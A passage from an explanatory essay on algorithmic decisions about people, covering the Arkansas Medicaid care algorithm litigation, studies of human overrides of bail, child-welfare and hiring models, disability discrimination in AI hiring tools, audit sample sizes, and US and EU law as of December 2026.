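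The algorithm caused only part of the loss of care. It ranked people by need, but the state set the number of care hours for each level, so even a perfect ranking could have left everyone with too little care.

### What the courts decided

The courts ruled mainly on how the state had introduced the algorithm and explained its results, not on whether it measured need well. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not explain the cuts adequately. He ordered the state to say in plain terms why it was reducing someone's hours and to be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health conditions. The following year the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs in the state case.

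In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm until the state had properly adopted a rule allowing it, as Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The state kept using the algorithm under an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court voted five to two to overturn that decision because it considered the emergency rule enough.

The state could not go back to having nurses set hours, because a federal Medicaid official told it that it "may not use nurse discretion," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In 2019 the state switched to a different algorithm, which De Liban said disqualified about 30% of the people who had previously qualified. Three people sued after losing some or all of their care while their appeals were pending. The state called those losses a mistake. The Eighth Circuit let their case proceed, and in 2023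 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Fries says he advises governments to let people adjust his algorithms' results, but that Arkansas officials did not follow this advice. Hoffman and colleagues' study of hiring managers gives reason for caution, because managers who often overruled a test hired people who left sooner. Bail decisions are a stronger test, because judges are supposed to consider little besides the risk that the algorithm predicts.

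*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies how judges in a large American city decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts whether each defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who released 70% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 70% it scored as least risky. No one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

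When judges overrode the algorithm, missed court dates and new arrests rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges were about as experienced as the others and had similar demographics and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent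 offence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable improvement in results.

The study shows that two people with the same power to make exceptions can use it in opposite ways, though it is not about disability. When a defendant has a mental illness, one judge might see a reason for detention and another a need for treatment. The better judges were much more likely to release people on conditions such as counselling.

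Public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions to override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Recommendations also influence judges beyond the information they contain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame if something goes wrong when they have followed the algorithm. A recruiter may likewise feel safer rejecting an unusual applicant when an algorithm recommends it.

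### Caseworkers who caught mistaken scores

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be taken into care, which a model calculates from official records. If the score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

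A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the system marked as needing approval to close, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing danger the system had missed than at clearing families it had wrongly marked as risky. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, investigation rates differed clearly only at the top of the scale. A disabled applicant with an unfairly low score needs a reviewer who can correct a wrongly unfavorable assessment.

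The workers most likely did better than most of the judges because many of the errors were factual. The system was reading some past records as zero, but the workers could look up the originals and had heard the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the model existed, so people trained alongside it might not do as well. The fault was an accident, so the researchers could not test these explanations. They found no sign that the model had widened or narrowed gaps by race or neighbourhood poverty. They did not report on disability, although the model uses records of behavioural health.

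Human overrides can also widen gaps between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled the tool's low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Recruiters who start from a model's list

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters, a model and a combination of the two at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there find candidates for vacancies in a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 a model has first shown them 100 suggestions, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. The data covered 58,765 vacancies. For each method, the researchers divided the share of women in the database who were selected by the share of men:

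| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |

The recruiters' choices were more balanced than the model's, and became more so as they looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the suggestions, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they saw in search results and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest the model may have learned old biases from the time when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photographs.

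The advantage of combining recruiters with the model's suggestions is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. For the jobs where they used them, the model's own list was slightly more balanced than its average, at 0.71, so some of the advantage may come from the type of job. The ratio compares women with men across the whole database, whether or not they suited the vacancy, and the researchers inferred many people's gender from first names. The researchers don't know whom the employers hired.

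The recruiters at Jobindex could not see names, photos or gender in their search results. An autistic applicant who has to appear on video before a reviewer has no such protection, so the Jobindex findings don't show that human review would help him.

A model can also help reviewers by changing what they pay attention to. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia tested this in choices involving disabled candidates, as Recouvreur (2026) describes for the university in *From bias to balance*. In one experiment, 238 human resources professionals chose between candidates. When the decision was complicated, they picked the disabled candidate 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. The gap was much smaller when the decision was simple.

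The researchers then gave evaluators a generative AI tool that prompted them to consider job-relevant skills and fairness. In complex decisions, evaluators chose disabled candidates significantly more often with this tool than with a standard AI assistant, sometimes almost twice as often. In some cases they chose disabled candidates more than half the time, which the researchers treat as a possible bias in their favor. The choices were hypothetical, so they don't show how the disabled candidates would have done at work. But the result fits the evidence from interviews and customer ratings, where asking a more specific question also narrowed the gap.

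### When an override brings the penalty back

Overrides seem to help most when the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as Meehl's broken leg, and can check it. They are riskier when the reviewer only has a different impression of the person. For example, a reviewer has good reason to change an autistic applicant's score if the transcript contains a wrong word, but not if the applicant merely seemed uninterested.

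The effect of human review also depends on which decisions the reviewer may change. Suppose a model assesses 200 qualified autistic applicants, passes 120 and rejects 80. A reviewer watches their interviews and reverses 40% of the decisions in each direction. This passes 32 of the rejected applicants but rejects 48 who had passed, leaving 104 passes, fewer than the model's 120. If the reviewer could only reverse rejections, 152 would pass. The FHA's mortgage software worked in a similar one-way fashion.

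The drawback of one-way review is that reviewers will also approve some rejected applicants who can't do the job. If the reviewers are no better than most of the bail judges, many of these approvals will be poor choices. An employer can limit this by checking how each reviewer's picks perform and giving the task to the reviewers who choose well.

### Why identical treatment can be discrimination

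For race and sex, US law mostly requires employers to treat applicants alike. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. For disability, treating everyone alike can be illegal. The ADA requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations for a disability it knows about, unless this would cause undue hardship. If a test screens out disabled people, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. And if an applicant has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, the test must measure the ability it is meant to measure, not the impairment.

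The dyslexic applicant discussed earlier failed a timed reasoning test only because she reads slowly. The employer gave everyone the same time limit, and its model may be perfectly consistent, but refusing her extra time could still break the law if fast reading is not part of the job. She doesn't need statistics to argue this, because the ADA protects an individual whom a test screens out as well as a group. An employer could therefore have an impact ratio of 1 for disabled applicants and still discriminate against her.

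A reasonable objection to accommodation is that it reintroduces the discretion the test was supposed to remove. Whoever decides whether a request is reasonable may be biased or inconsistent. Employers can avoid much of this by changing the test for everyone, as with the 27-minute limit on the reasoning test, but that won't cover every need. A deaf applicant may need captions, and a blind applicant may need a different test altogether.

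Accommodation also depends on applicants knowing what to ask for. If a model scores liveliness or penalizes long pauses, an applicant may not find out until after being rejected, if at all. Asking early means disclosing a disability, and the employer may still refuse, as the complaint against Intuit alleges it did.

Susan Scott-Parker, who advises companies on disability, argues in IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) that standard hiring processes are inevitably discriminatory and that employers must make adjustments at every stage. Her first claim is too strong if it means that every uniform test is unlawful, since many disabled applicants need no adjustment for a given test. But she is right about the stages, because captions in an interview don't help someone whom an inaccessible test has already eliminated. The ILO Global Business and Disability Network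 (2025) also warns that AI hiring tools can exclude disabled people automatically if employers don't actively oversee them.

### Why audits miss disability

Suppose a model selects 50% of non-disabled applicants and 40% of disabled ones. The impact ratio is 0.8, at the edge of what draws scrutiny. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Even if there are so many non-disabled applicants that their selection rate is practically certain, the number of disabled applicants the auditor needs is about

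(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 190

An auditor needs about 190 disabled applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap at the 5% significance threshold, assuming a 40% pass rate. If only 1% of applicants disclose a disability, finding 190 of them takes about 19,000 applications. A typical position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400. That would include about 24 people who disclosed a disability, and with so few the auditor would detect the gap only about one time in ten.

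Even 190 people may not be enough, because disabilities differ. Suppose five of the 190 use screen readers and the test fails all five, while the other 185 pass at the same 50% rate as non-disabled applicants. The overall pass rate for disabled applicants is 48.7%, so the impact ratio is 0.97 and the audit misses the problem. Applicants who disclose a disability may also differ from disabled applicants who don't, and the latter are counted in the comparison group.

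New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known audit requirement, doesn't cover disability. Since 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and the city's rules let them leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the city added disability without changing that rule, auditors could still omit a disability category that only 1% of applicants disclose.

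### The law in December 2026

The most important American case is still Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let claims under California law cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

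Lin has ruled that the claims can go forward but has not decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions. If the claim about proxies succeeds, a vendor will not be able to defend itself just by showing that its model has no data on disability.

The case may not directly help many disabled applicants. IHRB's commentary says they could join the collective action that the court allowed in 2025, but that decision covered claims under the federal age discrimination law. The whole case could be very large, since court filings cited by Sellers say about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. Few similar lawsuits have been filed, and Claims Journal reports that experts think this may be partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has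 used AI.

No federal statute specifically covers AI in hiring, so the ADA and other discrimination laws apply as they do to any test. Federal enforcement has weakened. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on how AI tools could violate the ADA. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give less priority to disparate-impact cases. Individuals can still sue, and the ADA's limits on tests that screen out disabled people still apply.

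Some states have gone further. Under California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity, for example, may discriminate against disabled people, and an employer may need to provide an accommodation. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including on disabled people, and has required them to tell applicants and workers when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these rules may not last.

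The European Union's AI Act treats systems that select or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Providers must test these systems for bias and design them so that people can oversee them, and employers must assign competent staff to that oversight. People will have a right to an explanation of a significant decision based on such a system. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as disability data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

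These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and most other high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets this as covering job interviews. The ban should protect an autistic applicant from software that infers enthusiasm from his face, but not from a model that scores the transcript of his interview.

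### Design choices for an AI judge

An AI judge is any AI system that scores, ranks or decides about people, such as one that allocates care or shortlists job applicants. The evidence supports four choices for anyone who builds or buys one.

Some applicants need another way to show the same ability, because speech recognition makes more errors with people who stutter and time limits can measure reading speed instead of reasoning. The employer should offer an alternative test to everyone without asking for a diagnosis, and hide the choice from whoever makes the decision, for the same reason it should hide a choice between human and AI interviewers. The employer should also check that the alternative isn't easier, since that would give some people an advantage unrelated to the job.

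**A system could send unfamiliar cases to a human reviewer instead of giving them a low score.** A model can measure how far an applicant's details are from its training data, as Li and colleagues' exploration bonus did. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of medical diagnosis in which dividing cases between a model and people in this way was more accurate than using either alone. The Allegheny results suggest giving the reviewer the original evidence as well as the score, and the bail results suggest choosing reviewers by their record. A reviewer who doesn't need to see or hear the applicant should work from a corrected transcript. Routing will miss some errors, because a garbled transcript may resemble the training data.

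**People need reasons and a real appeal.** De Liban says that of 196 people who appealed against their care cuts in Arkansas at one point, only nine won. In Seattle, about 80% of the removed drivers whom a union centre helped got their accounts back. The cases differ in many ways, but the drivers had experienced help and could take their case to an independent arbitrator. Idaho used a tool similar to Arkansas's for home care, and a lawyer quoted by The Markup said an official hearing an appeal there would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. An appeal therefore needs a reviewer who can see the inputs, understand the calculation and change the outcome. The decision notice should name the facts that mattered, as the federal judge required in Arkansas, so that an amputee could see that the form recorded healthy feet.

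Tech Policy Press points out that winning an individual appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal the same mistake. When an appeal reveals an error like the missing diabetes data, the operator should correct the rule and recalculate everyone's result, even if they never appealed.

Few employers have 19,000 applications for similar jobs, but a vendor may, which could make it possible to audit a hiring test by disability. If applicants had disclosed a disability in 1% of the 4.2 million applications in the pymetrics data, there would be 42,000 to analyze, although many fewer for each job's model. An independent auditor could collect this information separately from the hiring file, which would protect applicants who don't want an employer to know. The auditor could ask what people needed to take the test, such as a screen reader, captions or more time. This wouldn't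 require a diagnosis, and it would be more useful than a single box for disability, because a low pass rate among people who use screen readers would point to the part of the test that needs fixing.
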